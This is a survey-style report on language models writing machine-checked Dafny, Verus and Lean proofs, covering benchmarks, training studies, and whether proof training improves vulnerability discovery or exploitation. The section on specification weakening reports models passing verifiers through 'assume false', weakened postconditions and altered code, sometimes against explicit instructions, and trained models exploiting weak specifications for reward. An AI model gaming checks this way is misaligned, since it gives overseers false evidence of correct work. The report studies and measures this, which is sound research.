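# Language models trained to write verified code and proofs, and what is known of their offensive security skill

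## Verified code, formal proofs and the question of offensive skill

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample of inputs. The idea dates from the 1960s, but the proofs took so much expert labour that for decades only a few critical systems were verified. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the usual example, seL4, an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a language for machine-checked proofs.

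Language models can now write a program together with a proof that it is correct, and a machine checks the result. Over the same period, they have become good at finding security holes in software. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Both tasks require reading code very closely, so training a model to prove programs correct may also make it better at breaking them. An experiment could test this, but it is not clear that anyone has run one.

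### Verifying a short program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a tool that automatically checks whether a program meets its specification. The Dafny method below searches an array of integers from the left and returns the first position where the value `v` occurs, or the length of the array if `v` is absent.

```
method FirstIndex(a: array<int>, v: int) returns (p: int)
  ensures 0 <= p <= a.Length
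  ensures p < a.Length ==> a[p] == v
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < p ==> a[j] != v
{
  p := 0;
  while p < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= p <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < p ==> a[j] != v
  {
    if a[p] == v { return; }
    p := p + 1;
  }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the specification. Each is a postcondition, which must be true whenever the method returns: the answer is between 0 and the length of the array, `v` is at that position if the answer is a valid index, and `v` does not occur before it. The arrow `==>` means "implies". A specification may also contain preconditions, which the caller must guarantee. Linear search needs none, but binary search would need one because it only works on a sorted array.

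The loop, the comparison and the increment are the implementation, the part that runs. The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations and do nothing at run time. The verifier needs them because it cannot determine how many times the loop will run. A loop invariant states a fact that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves, so it holds however many passes there are. Without the second invariant, verification fails even though the program is still correct, because nothing connects the loop to the third postcondition.

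From all this the verifier derives proof obligations, the logical conditions that must hold before the program counts as verified. For `FirstIndex` they are roughly these:

- The invariants hold on entry. With `p` at 0 there are no earlier positions, so the second invariant has nothing to be false about.
- Each pass preserves them. The loop only moves on from position `p` after finding that `v` is not there.
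- Every array access is within bounds. The loop condition guarantees `p < a.Length` at the moment of reading `a[p]`.
- The postconditions hold at both exits. On the early return `a[p]` equals `v`. When the loop runs out, `p` equals the length.
- The loop stops. The distance `a.Length - p` shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts obligations into postconditions, preconditions, safety, loop invariants and termination. Its illustration is a search much like `FirstIndex`. `FirstIndex` produces every kind of obligation except preconditions.

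Suppose the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<` in the loop condition. If `v` is in the array, the search returns before it runs past the end, so a test suite that only looks for values that are present will pass. If `v` is absent, the last pass reads one position beyond the end. Dafny rejects this version because it cannot prove the access safe. In C, which does not prevent such a read, this would be a memory safety bug. According to the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, such bugs account for 70% of security vulnerabilities.

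But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Without its third postcondition, `FirstIndex` would still verify if its whole body were `p := a.Length`, which never reads the array's elements. Getting a program accepted by making its specification easier to satisfy is called specification weakening. It matters a great deal when a model is rewarded for passing the verifier, so a verified rate (the share of benchmark tasks on which the checker accepts a model's answer) should count only answers that leave the specification intact.

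### Solvers and written proofs

Dafny proves the obligations above automatically, without a handwritten proof. It turns them into formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that works out whether formulas about integers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. In effect, Z3 looks for an array, value and position for which an obligation fails. If there is none, the obligation holds. If Z3 finds one, or stops without an answer, the programmer sees an error. According to the official Dafny tutorial, such errors have two main causes: either the code and the specification disagree, or they agree but the tool cannot prove it.

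With a proof assistant, a person or a model writes the argument instead. To verify linear search in Lean, one might define it as a recursive function on a list and argue by induction. This means showing that the claim holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for a list, it still holds when an element is added to the front. At each step Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goal. The user enters tactics, which are instructions that transform the goal, until no goals are left. A small trusted core, the kernel, then checks the finished proof.

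Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes the choice between the two as a trade-off: more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. The systems that matter most for language models run from heavy reliance on a solver to heavy reliance on written proof:

| System | What people verify with it | How the obligations get proved |
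|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Programs in its own language, which compiles to C#, Java, Go and others | A solver, guided by annotations |
| Verus | Programs in Rust | A solver, guided by annotations |
| F* | Programs in its own language, with very expressive types | A solver, plus tactics |
| Isabelle | Mathematics, and programs modelled inside it | Written proofs, with strong automation that can call outside provers |
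| Rocq (formerly Coq) | Mathematics, and programs modelled inside it | Written tactic scripts |
| Lean | Mathematics, and programs modelled inside it | Written tactic scripts, drawing on a large shared library |

The distinction between verified code and formal proofs is becoming less clear. Slides from the project behind Lean (2026) list several tools that generate proof obligations inside Lean, including Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier. According to the same slides, this approach has not scaled so far.

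A tool's position on this line determines what a model has to write. In Dafny, the model often has to supply a few well-chosen invariants, while in Lean it has to write the entire argument and choose the right lemmas from a very large library. A model that is good at one of these tasks is not necessarily good at the other.

### What training changes and what a checker changes

A verification-trained model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been further trained on verified code or formal proofs. A general-purpose model such as Claude also writes proofs when asked, but its developer has published no specialisation for the task. Developers train models for verification in two main ways. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, here programs or proofs that a checker has accepted. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, software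 scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour high-scoring attempts. Proofs suit reinforcement learning because the checker can score them without human grading.

Either sort of model can also run as an agent, in a loop with tools. It submits a candidate, reads which obligations failed, revises and tries again. Ma and colleagues allow theirs up to 20 turns. Kleppmann thinks proof writing suits language models so well because it hardly matters if they make things up, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to retry. An extreme case is Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, in which many copies of Claude worked on one Lean proof in parallel. The first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements, which they could use to decide what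 to prove next.

That gain came from organising the work differently, with no change in the weights. A checker or a better work plan can raise a model's verified rate, but it leaves the model itself unchanged, so there is no reason to think the model has become a better attacker; only training could do that. Ma and colleagues observe that almost all systems pairing models with verifiers call the verifier only when the model is answering, and never update the weights. The question of offensive skill therefore arises for considerably fewer models than the literature on AI and verification would suggest.

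### Discovery and exploitation

Offensive security skill consists of finding a flaw that an attacker could use (discovery) and using it (exploitation). Zero Day Engineering's *VXCON2024 Keynote* (2024) attributes discovery to pattern recognition and exploitation to "dynamic reasoning in a tight empirical feedback loop", meaning repeated trial against a running program.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) places the proof of concept between security analysis and the exploit. Security analysis explains a flaw. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is reachable, for instance by crashing the program. An exploit uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as unauthorised access. The paper also warns that public repositories use the terms "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a reported exploit may only crash the program.

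The faulty `<=` version of `FirstIndex` shows how much the stages can differ. Discovering the bug means noticing that the loop runs past the end of the array when the value is absent, and any array without the value demonstrates it. Whether an attacker could gain anything from the bug depends on what is in memory after the array, which cannot be determined from the code.

The benchmark *ExploitGym* measures exploitation separately from discovery by giving an agent a codebase with a known vulnerability and an input that already triggers it. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, succeeded 181 times when Anthropic re-ran the experiment. A single "cyber" score would be a poor measure of the effects of proof training, which might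 change a model's skill at discovery or exploitation without changing the other.

### Reasons to expect a shared skill

The theoretical argument comes from Peter O'Hearn, whose paper *Incorrectness logic* calls program correctness and incorrectness "two sides of the same coin". Write post(C, P) for the set of states that a program C can reach from starting states satisfying P. The classical logic of correctness, due to Tony Hoare, proves statements of the form

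post(C, P) ⊆ Q

so that every reachable outcome satisfies Q. O'Hearn's logic reverses the inclusion:

Q ⊆ post(C, P)

Now every outcome in Q can happen, so if Q describes an error, the bug is real. For the correct `FirstIndex`, a Hoare-style proof shows that all outcomes meet the three postconditions. For the faulty one, an O'Hearn-style proof shows that the program, starting from an array without `v`, reads past the end. *Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, 2023) presents a single logic for both kinds of reasoning, in which any false specification can be disproved.

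These are facts about logics, and a model could easily learn to use only half of one. The claim about skill also requires that proving code correct and attacking it involve some of the same mental work. The usual argument for this overlap concerns edge cases. Kleppmann stresses that a proof has to hold even in odd cases that nobody thought to test, which is where vulnerabilities tend to be. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, covers the attacker's side, stating that exploiting a flaw requires a deep understanding of what a program's code means, as does tracing the flaw to its root cause. If the mental work does overlap, a model should find more flaws after proof training than before, with no security training in between. The gain should be largest for flaws that correspond directly to proof obligations, like reads beyond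 the end of an array.

Failed proofs offer a more specific mechanism, because an attempt to verify the `<=` version gets stuck at exactly the line where the flaw is. Verification projects have exposed real bugs this way, and Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that writing down precise specifications and obligations helped engineers see several errors that ordinary review had missed. But as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out, the error message often does not show whether the problem is in the code, the specification or the proof approach. So the skill that would carry over is telling a false property from one that is true but hard to prove. Researchers could test this without any attack by giving a model a mixture of both and checking whether proof training helps it tell them apart.

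A looser argument draws on how security skill has arisen so far. Tan notes that Mythos Preview reportedly received no explicit security training, and that its abilities emerged from better code comprehension, reasoning and tool use. If general improvement in handling code can produce security skill, perhaps improvement through proofs can as well. But general progress improves both proof and security skills, as Galois essentially observes when it credits the same technology with speeding up attacks and making proofs affordable. Newer models will score higher on both whether or not either ability contributes to the other, so a correlation across models would not show whether proof training improves security skill. Comparing copies of one model with and without the proof training could show whether it does.

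### Reasons to expect separate skills

Galois also states the best-known difference between defence and attack, which is that "attackers only need to find one good bug", while defenders must find all of them. Saebo and colleagues describe the same asymmetry. Both are discussing the burden on defenders, not training, but the asymmetry also applies to the tasks of verifying and attacking a program. Verifying a program means showing that its specification holds for every input, while attacking it means finding one input for which the specification fails. These two claims are logical negations of each other, but establishing them takes quite different work. The hard part of a proof is usually inventing invariants that cover every case. An attacker needs no invariants and can ignore most of the program, guess, and be wrong a thousand times with little consequence.

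There is some evidence that models treat proving a claim and finding a flaw in it as separate jobs. Category Labs found that models asked for a Rocq proof will often spend days trying to prove something false, then produce a counterexample immediately when somebody asks for one. They were already able to find the flaw, but the proof task did not bring out that ability. This is one company's experience with a small sample and general-purpose models. It does suggest that proof training could make a model more persistent at proving but no better at looking for flaws, a possibility the optimistic argument leaves out. The model's verified rate would then rise while discovery stayed flat or even dropped.

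Another objection is that exploitation depends on knowledge that collections of Dafny programs or Lean proofs contain very little of. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas Ptacek (2026) argues that models are so good at this work because they have absorbed the full library of documented bug classes and many details of how particular programs work internally. His example is font rendering, a dull subject that exploit developers had to master because font code was exposed to attackers. Willison (2026) summarizes the explanation as stored knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* identifies the sources of that knowledge as research papers, conference talks and write-ups of hacking competitions.

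Some of what an exploit depends on is not in the source code. CSET gives the example of defences that randomise where a program's data sits in memory, which constrain the attacker at run time but do not appear in the vulnerable code. Proofs have a similar limit. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib with many generated inputs revealed a buffer overflow in the underlying Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

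On this view, proof training might improve discovery but should do little for exploitation, and text about the target should help a model more than any number of extra proofs. But Ptacek quotes an old friend at a large vendor who expects layered defences to keep exploits difficult, and who thinks the future still belongs to people who can apply formal methods and program analysis. If the friend is right, a proof-trained model's advantage over the same model without proof training should grow as targets get harder.

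## Benchmark results for verified code in Dafny and Verus

To test whether proof training makes a model a better attacker, researchers first need to measure how well it writes proofs. The usual measure for Dafny and Verus is the verified rate. A rate means little on its own because benchmarks differ in how much of the work they leave to the model, how many attempts they allow and how strictly they check the answers.

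### Three kinds of task

For example, an annotation task could use `FirstIndex`, the array search from the previous section. The model gets the whole program except the two `invariant` lines and has to restore them or write others that work as well. It passes if Dafny verifies the file, the preconditions and postconditions are unchanged, and nothing in the file makes the verifier accept a claim without proof.

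In a vericoding task, the model gets only the signature and the three postconditions. It writes the loop and the invariants itself, and may pick a different algorithm that is easier to prove correct. It passes if the verifier accepts the code against the given specification. The name comes from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts it with "vibe coding", where a model writes possibly buggy code from a loose description.

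In a third kind of task, the model starts from an English sentence, such as "return the first position of `v` in the array", and writes both the specification and the program. Passing the verifier is then not enough to show that the program is correct, because the model could write a specification that any program satisfies. Somebody has to read the specification, or run the program on test cases that the model didn't write.

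### Restoring annotations: DafnyBench

Loughridge and colleagues built DafnyBench in 2024 from 782 programs that Dafny could already verify, taken from smaller benchmarks and GitHub. The programs average 53 lines. The researchers deleted the invariants and assertions and gave each model up to ten attempts to put them back, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in June 2024, succeeded on 68% of the programs.

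In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues ran newer models on the same programs with the original prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89.2%, and 96.8% of the programs were solved by at least one model, which the abstract rounds down to 96%. A user could reach the higher figure by running every model, since the verifier identifies correct answers automatically, but would have to pay for them all. GPT-5 solved only 72%, which Bursuc and colleagues attribute to a cap on the length of its answers.

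A better procedure can raise scores as much as a newer model. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, January 2026) scored 86.2% on DafnyBench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet score was 16 percentage points higher than with verifier feedback alone. One addition removes invariants that the verifier cannot prove, then checks whether the rest are enough. Another is a list of eight general hints, which added about ten points. One hint tells the model to assert that a slice running the full length of an array equals the whole array. This is obvious to programmers, but Dafny sometimes needs it stated explicitly. DafnyBench therefore partly measures familiarity with the limits of Dafny's verifier, which has little to do with understanding the program.

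Banerjee and colleagues also found that 70 of the 782 programs did not compile in the form given to the model, because the scripts that stripped out the annotations had damaged them. Repairing all 70 raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 3.6 points. The damage also casts some doubt on the 2025 union figure of 96.8% verified, since only 91% of the programs compiled as distributed. Some accepted answers probably included repairs to the program text, which the original rules allowed as long as the preconditions and postconditions stayed the same.

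The newest score here, from June 2026, is 92.7% (725 programs verified). *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached it by putting Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Dafny, a running set of notes on what has failed, and a second model that reviews each attempt. The paper reports a 6.5-point gain over the best earlier result, but its comparison leaves out Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 89.2%, so the real margin over a single model is 3.5 points.

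| Date | Model and set-up | Attempts | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Up to 10 | 68% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 10 | 89.2% |
| September 2025 | At least one of several models | Up to 10 each | 96.8% |
| January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | Up to 10 | 86.2% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 1 | 68.5% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | Up to 20 | 92.7% |

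Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well in one attempt as Claude 3 Opus had done in ten, so the models themselves improved. Feedback from the verifier added another 24 points, most of it within the first five rounds. Few programs in DafnyBench remain unsolved, so it can no longer separate strong models very well. Researchers will need a harder benchmark to detect the effect of proof training on a strong model.

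### Writing the code as well: vericoding

The benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of the numerical library NumPy. Language models translated many of them from one language to another. Quality checks reduced the set to 10,868 tasks.

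Nine general-purpose models then tried the tasks, with five attempts each, or ten on a set of arithmetic problems with very large numbers. The headline results are 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. These are again unions, and the best single models did much worse (all figures are from September 2025, and the Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with looser specifications, which the researchers scored separately):

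| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models | Large-number arithmetic, at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% | 12.9% |

Dafny and Verus both rely on the solver Z3, so the choice of solver doesn't explain the gap between their results. Bursuc and colleagues point out that integers in Dafny have no size limit, whereas Verus checks real Rust code, in which a sum can overflow, and the model has to prove that this never happens. Verus is also newer, with fewer examples to learn from. The automatic translations often confused Verus's types for specifications with its types for running code, so some of the gap reflects the quality of the tasks rather than their difficulty.

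The arithmetic problems are simplified versions of 13 functions common in cryptography, an area where people use formal verification. They were by far the hardest set in Dafny, where the best single model, GPT-5 mini, solved 26% of them.

Across the benchmark, models had little trouble writing the code but failed on the proof. Longer answers failed more often, but the length of the specification was a weak predictor of failure. Adding an English description to the prompt did not significantly improve results on 157 tasks that had one. The study cost about $25,000 for 55,397 model-task pairs, or less than 50 cents each.

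In June 2026, Breen and colleagues made a harder benchmark, LCB-Pro-Dafny, by translating 250 problems from programming competitions. The model gets both the English problem and the specification. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt, and AxDafny solved 56.4%, including 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. Unlike on DafnyBench, the score kept rising with further rounds.

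### Functions from real systems: VeruSAGE-Bench

The tasks described so far are all small. Bursuc and colleagues say theirs usually take fewer than 100 lines to solve. For *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) took 849 functions from eight real systems that experts had already verified with Verus. The systems include an operating system, a memory allocator, a storage system and Anvil, which verifies controllers for clusters of servers. They published the benchmark in December 2025 and revised it in 2026.

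Each task is a single file containing one function, everything it depends on, and no proofs. The model has to write the function's proof, and Verus accepts the rest of the file without proof. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks. Loop invariants make up most of the proof text in one earlier benchmark but less than 2% here, because systems code has few loops. Human experts relied far more on helper lemmas, smaller facts that they proved separately and then combined.

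With an ordinary coding agent that could run Verus any number of times, the verification rates were 17% for o4-mini, 50% for GPT-5, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4, 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94% for Claude Opus 4.5. Memorised answers do not explain the top scores, because Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the functions in one of the systems, the operating system Atmosphere, which was not yet public when the models were trained. Yang and colleagues also built a special agent with detailed instructions about Verus. It raised o4-mini's rate from 17% to 41% but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%, apparently because it forced the model to work in small steps.

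Opus 4.5 took 15 minutes and cost $13.65 per function on average, and one failed attempt cost more than $500. Even strong models rarely succeed without feedback. Sonnet 4.5 got the proof right at the first attempt on only 3% of tasks. Its finished proofs had a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human ones, and many of the extra lines were unnecessary. Yang and colleagues explain that the models often guess which facts are needed and leave Verus to determine which ones are.

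### Combining small proofs into large ones

The 94% also partly reflects help from human experts. In 460 of the tasks, the file includes the statements of the helper lemmas that the experts used, though not their proofs, so the problem is already broken into smaller pieces. When Yang and colleagues deleted those statements, Opus 4.5 fell only from 92% to 87% on the same tasks, but its cost rose to $52 per task. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71% to 57%. On the Anvil controllers, where the human proofs use long chains of lemmas, Opus 4.5 solved 41% at $96 per task. The usual obstacle there was finding an invariant that every step of the system preserves, which often has to be stronger than the property being proved.

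*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests composition in Dafny with a benchmark called DafnyComp. Breen and colleagues describe the benchmark as requiring specifications and annotations across multiple programs. This is difficult because a function's specification must be strong enough for its callers to use but weak enough to prove.

Yang and colleagues also tested a few tasks in the full project rather than in a single prepared file. Sonnet 4.5 proved all three from a small key-value store, at about twice the cost. Of two tasks from Atmosphere, which has more than 150 files, it proved one and ran out of its token allowance on the other after spending over $40. Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that 94% overstates what a model could do if given only a codebase. Yang and colleagues likewise say they have no evidence that models can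 break a project-level goal into the right specifications for each function.

### Testing the steps in between: VCoT-Bench

If models often guess, a verified rate could credit them with reasoning they did not do. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, tried to test the reasoning directly. They extracted the proofs that Z3 had found for 150 small Verus programs. These proofs are unreadable (one short program produced 10,003 lines, mostly trivial equalities), so a series of language models rewrote them as ordinary Verus annotations, and Verus checked the result. For `FirstIndex`, the rewritten proof might state that `a[p]` differs from `v` once the `if` test has failed, a fact that the verifier normally derives automatically.

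Xie and Wang then deleted parts of the expanded proofs to make 1,988 tasks, and asked ten models to fill the gaps without feedback from Verus. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 72% when a tenth of the proof was missing and 17% when all of it was missing. Gaps in the middle of a proof were harder than gaps at either end, and the same model scored 46% in the middle and 69% at the beginning. It also did much better on loop invariants (69%) than on assertions (40%), which depend on the exact state of the program at one point.

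Xie and Wang conclude that models rely on nearby text rather than reasoning from first principles, but the scoring makes this hard to accept in full. Verus checked only the syntax of the answers, and GPT-5 mini judged whether they were right, agreeing with the researchers 93% of the time on a sample. An answer with the right meaning but faulty syntax got half credit, and one with only the right syntax got a quarter. Most of the expanded steps are also unnecessary for verification, since the original programs pass with far fewer. A model might therefore lose marks for leaving out a step that Verus doesn't need. The same Sonnet 4.5 proved 81% of the much larger functions in VeruSAGE-Bench when it could run the verifier. VCoT-Bench does show that models are poor at reproducing a solver's reasoning unaided, which is a different skill from producing a valid proof.

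### Starting from English

In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had the model write the specification too. They spent about 350 hours writing verified Dafny solutions to 60 problems from an online programming judge. In April 2026 they compared seven open-weight models on 11 of those problems.

Given only the English description, four of the seven models never produced a verified program (the paper's text gives five, but its results table shows Qwen 3.6-35B solving up to two problems). The best model, Gemma 4-31B, solved 6 of the 11 problems. Most of the failures were simple syntax errors. When the prompt included the method's signature, every model solved at least 5 problems at its best setting, and GPT-OSS-120B went from 0 to 7. With Dafny's error messages and up to ten repairs, Gemma 4-31B solved 10 of the 11 even without the signature.

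So the early failures came more from not knowing how to write Dafny than from weak reasoning. The exact numbers are not very reliable, though. Each problem counts for nine percentage points, and the figures above are the best of several temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. At one setting, Gemma 4-31B solved 5 problems with three attempts but only 3 with five attempts, which can only be chance. The paper's error counts also list 438 verified runs out of 470 for Qwen 3.6-35B with the English description alone, which is hard to reconcile with two problems solved.

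### Specification weakening and other ways to pass

A model can get a program accepted without proving the intended program correct. The crudest way is to insert a command such as `assume false`, from which the verifier can derive anything. A subtler way is to weaken the specification by replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`, or by redefining a term in the specification so that it always holds. A model can also change the program instead of the specification. Banerjee and colleagues show a case in which the model changed a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a` so that its invariant would hold.

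Early benchmarks were exposed to all of this because models rewrote the whole file and only rough text comparisons checked for changes. Banerjee and colleagues say these checks missed some cases and so inflated earlier scores. Nobody seems to have recalculated the 68% from 2024, so the size of the error is unknown. The best indication comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran models with and without a tool that reports illegal changes. Without the tool, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%, even though the instructions forbade cheating. With it, every model cheated on less than 1.5% of tasks.

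Later benchmarks block these tricks in several ways. Bursuc and colleagues let the model return only the missing blocks, which their software inserts into a file whose specification the model cannot change. DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the answer and requires the rest to match the original program exactly. AxDafny checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still there. That check alone would let a model add a precondition, which also makes a specification easier to satisfy. AxDafny also has a second model review each answer for tricks that the fixed rules miss.

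None of these checks helps if the specification is too weak. One Lean task in the vericoding benchmark was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required only that every element of the result come from the list and appear once, and that the result be in order. The empty list meets these requirements, and a model returned it. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had been badly translated, so roughly a quarter of these passes were for a different task from the one intended.

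Weak specifications also distort training. In 2026, Tan trained models on Dafny tasks and the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. A study of proof training that relied on such a score could easily overstate the skill a model gained from training.

Running the program on outside tests is the most direct check. Erfan and colleagues used test cases contributed by competitive programmers and found several programs that had verified only because the model wrote a trivial specification. Breen and colleagues compiled their verified competition programs to Python and ran the original tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. No program gave a wrong answer, which is encouraging, but a program that timed out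 may not have reached a test it would have answered incorrectly. The proofs did not cover speed because the specifications did not include it.

### What the scores show, and what they say about finding vulnerabilities

By the first half of 2026, general-purpose models could supply the missing proof for more than 90% of short Dafny programs and a similar share of individual functions in real Rust systems. They needed error feedback from a verifier and usually several attempts. Results fall when the model must also write the code, and costs rise steeply when it must break up a large proof by itself. Almost all of these scores come from general-purpose models, so they provide very little evidence about the effects of proof training.

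The results are even weaker evidence of skill at finding vulnerabilities. The programs in DafnyBench and VeruSAGE-Bench have already been verified as correct, so the model never has to decide whether there is a bug, and does best by assuming there is none. A model that stopped to report a suspected flaw would fail the task. In vericoding, the only bugs are in the model's own drafts, and the verifier reports where each proof fails. Someone looking for a vulnerability has to search other people's code without that help, and the code may not contain one.

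Dafny rejects bugs like the `<=` in the faulty `FirstIndex`. Such bugs are dangerous in low-level memory handling, but VeruSAGE-Bench excludes much of that code because it leaves out the Verus features for handling unsafe data types.

The closest thing to a test of discovery was accidental. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a file from Atmosphere with 13 lemmas, 10 of which the human experts had not yet proved. According to one lemma, if you remove the first element of a sequence, its value no longer appears in the rest. After several failed proofs, the model produced a counterexample, the sequence 1, 1. It found five faulty lemmas in the file, and the experts confirmed all five. Finding such errors is the skill that seemed most likely to carry over from proofs to security. But this was one model and one file, and the errors were in lemmas, which never run and which nobody could attack.

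## Training models against the Dafny, Verus and Nagini verifiers

Several research groups have trained open-weight models on verified code and tested them before and after training. The models are small, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and nearly all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Comparing results before and after shows the overall effect of the training. Isolating the effect of one part of the training also requires a control arm, a model trained identically except for that part.

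### Supervised training on synthetic programs

Most of these projects start by generating data, because very little verified code exists. For *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) searched the internet for Dafny programs and found about 1,200 usable ones. Data for Verus is even scarcer, with eight open-source verified systems totaling less than 200,000 lines.

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write Dafny programs, starting from programming-contest problems that come with a Python solution and test cases. For each problem, the model writes a signature, a specification and tests, then an implementation with its proof. The pipeline keeps the result if the model has not changed the preconditions or removed any postconditions, Dafny verifies the file, and the compiled program passes the tests.

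This works only if the specification is strong to begin with, and Bakšys and colleagues noticed that repeated rounds of error correction made specifications weaker. They therefore tested each specification against known answers. For example, `FirstIndex` should return 0 for the array 7, 7 with `v` equal to 7, so the specification has to accept 0. The pipeline then swaps in a wrong answer, such as 2, which the specification has to reject. The full specification does, but without the third postcondition it would accept 2, the length of the array, which the function returns when `v` is absent.

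The pipeline produced 2,751 verified programs. Bakšys and colleagues turned these into about 19,000 training examples by making several exercises from each run, such as writing a specification from English, writing code from a specification and restoring deleted annotations. More than a third of the examples show how to repair a failed attempt. The team then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

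On DafnySynthesis, a benchmark with 178 test tasks, the model gets an English description, a signature and three test cases, and writes both the specification and the program. An answer passes if it verifies and its specification is not trivial. Training raised the share of tasks solved within five attempts from 15.8% to 65.8%, and the share solved in a single attempt from 7.5% to 39.0%. GPT-4 had scored 53.4% within five attempts when the benchmark came out in 2024.

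Fine-tuning raised the share of DafnyBench programs that the model verified within ten attempts from 32.4% to 56.9%. Bakšys and colleagues found that Dafny verifies 26.9% of these programs with no annotations, so the model's own contribution rose from about five percentage points to 30.

Bakšys and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of the quality controls. Leaving out the specification checks lowered the DafnySynthesis score from 65.8% to 58.4%, and leaving out the test cases lowered it to 59.6%. Neither change made much difference on DafnyBench, where the specification is already given. So the checks account for about seven of the 50 points gained. The rest could be skill at proof or familiarity with Dafny, which the base model mostly lacked. The study has no control to separate the two.

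### Millions of Verus programs, or a few thousand worked examples

Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a far larger dataset for Verus in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*. They generated programs in two ways. In the first, they gave a fine-tuned model the opening of a prompt that normally ends with a Rust program, and the model invented the program and then proved it. They stopped once 95% of the latest 500 outputs were near-copies of earlier ones. In the second, Verus experts wrote nearly 1,000 short programs, each illustrating one feature from the official tutorial, and the model wrote thousands of variations on each. After removing duplicates and programs that failed verification, they had 6.9 million programs.

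Di and colleagues added 4,557 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as an agent on Verus proofs, including its reasoning, its failed attempts and the error messages. About 1,400 of these records came from three of the eight real systems in VeruSAGE-Bench, so they tested only on functions from the other five.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on two earlier datasets. One came from AlphaVerus, which translates small Dafny programs into Verus, and the other from SAFE, which adds proofs to existing small Rust programs. The table shows the share of tasks solved within 100 attempts, without feedback from the verifier.

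| Training data | Small programs (VerusBench) | Functions from real systems (VeruSAGE-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 10% |
| AlphaVerus | 22% | 11% |
| SAFE | 65% | 6% |
| 6.9 million synthetic programs | 79% | 15% |
| 4,557 agent records | 47% | 35% |
| Synthetic programs and agent records | 75% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for reference | 72% | 46% |

Di and colleagues had expected the small programs in both older datasets to be a poor guide to systems code, because they consist mostly of loops and invariants, which are rare in such code. Training on a few thousand worked examples improved results on functions from real systems far more than training on several million finished programs. Much of the trained model's success on these functions therefore comes from imitating a stronger model. Its 100 attempts cost $0.17 per task, compared with $8.04 for Claude.

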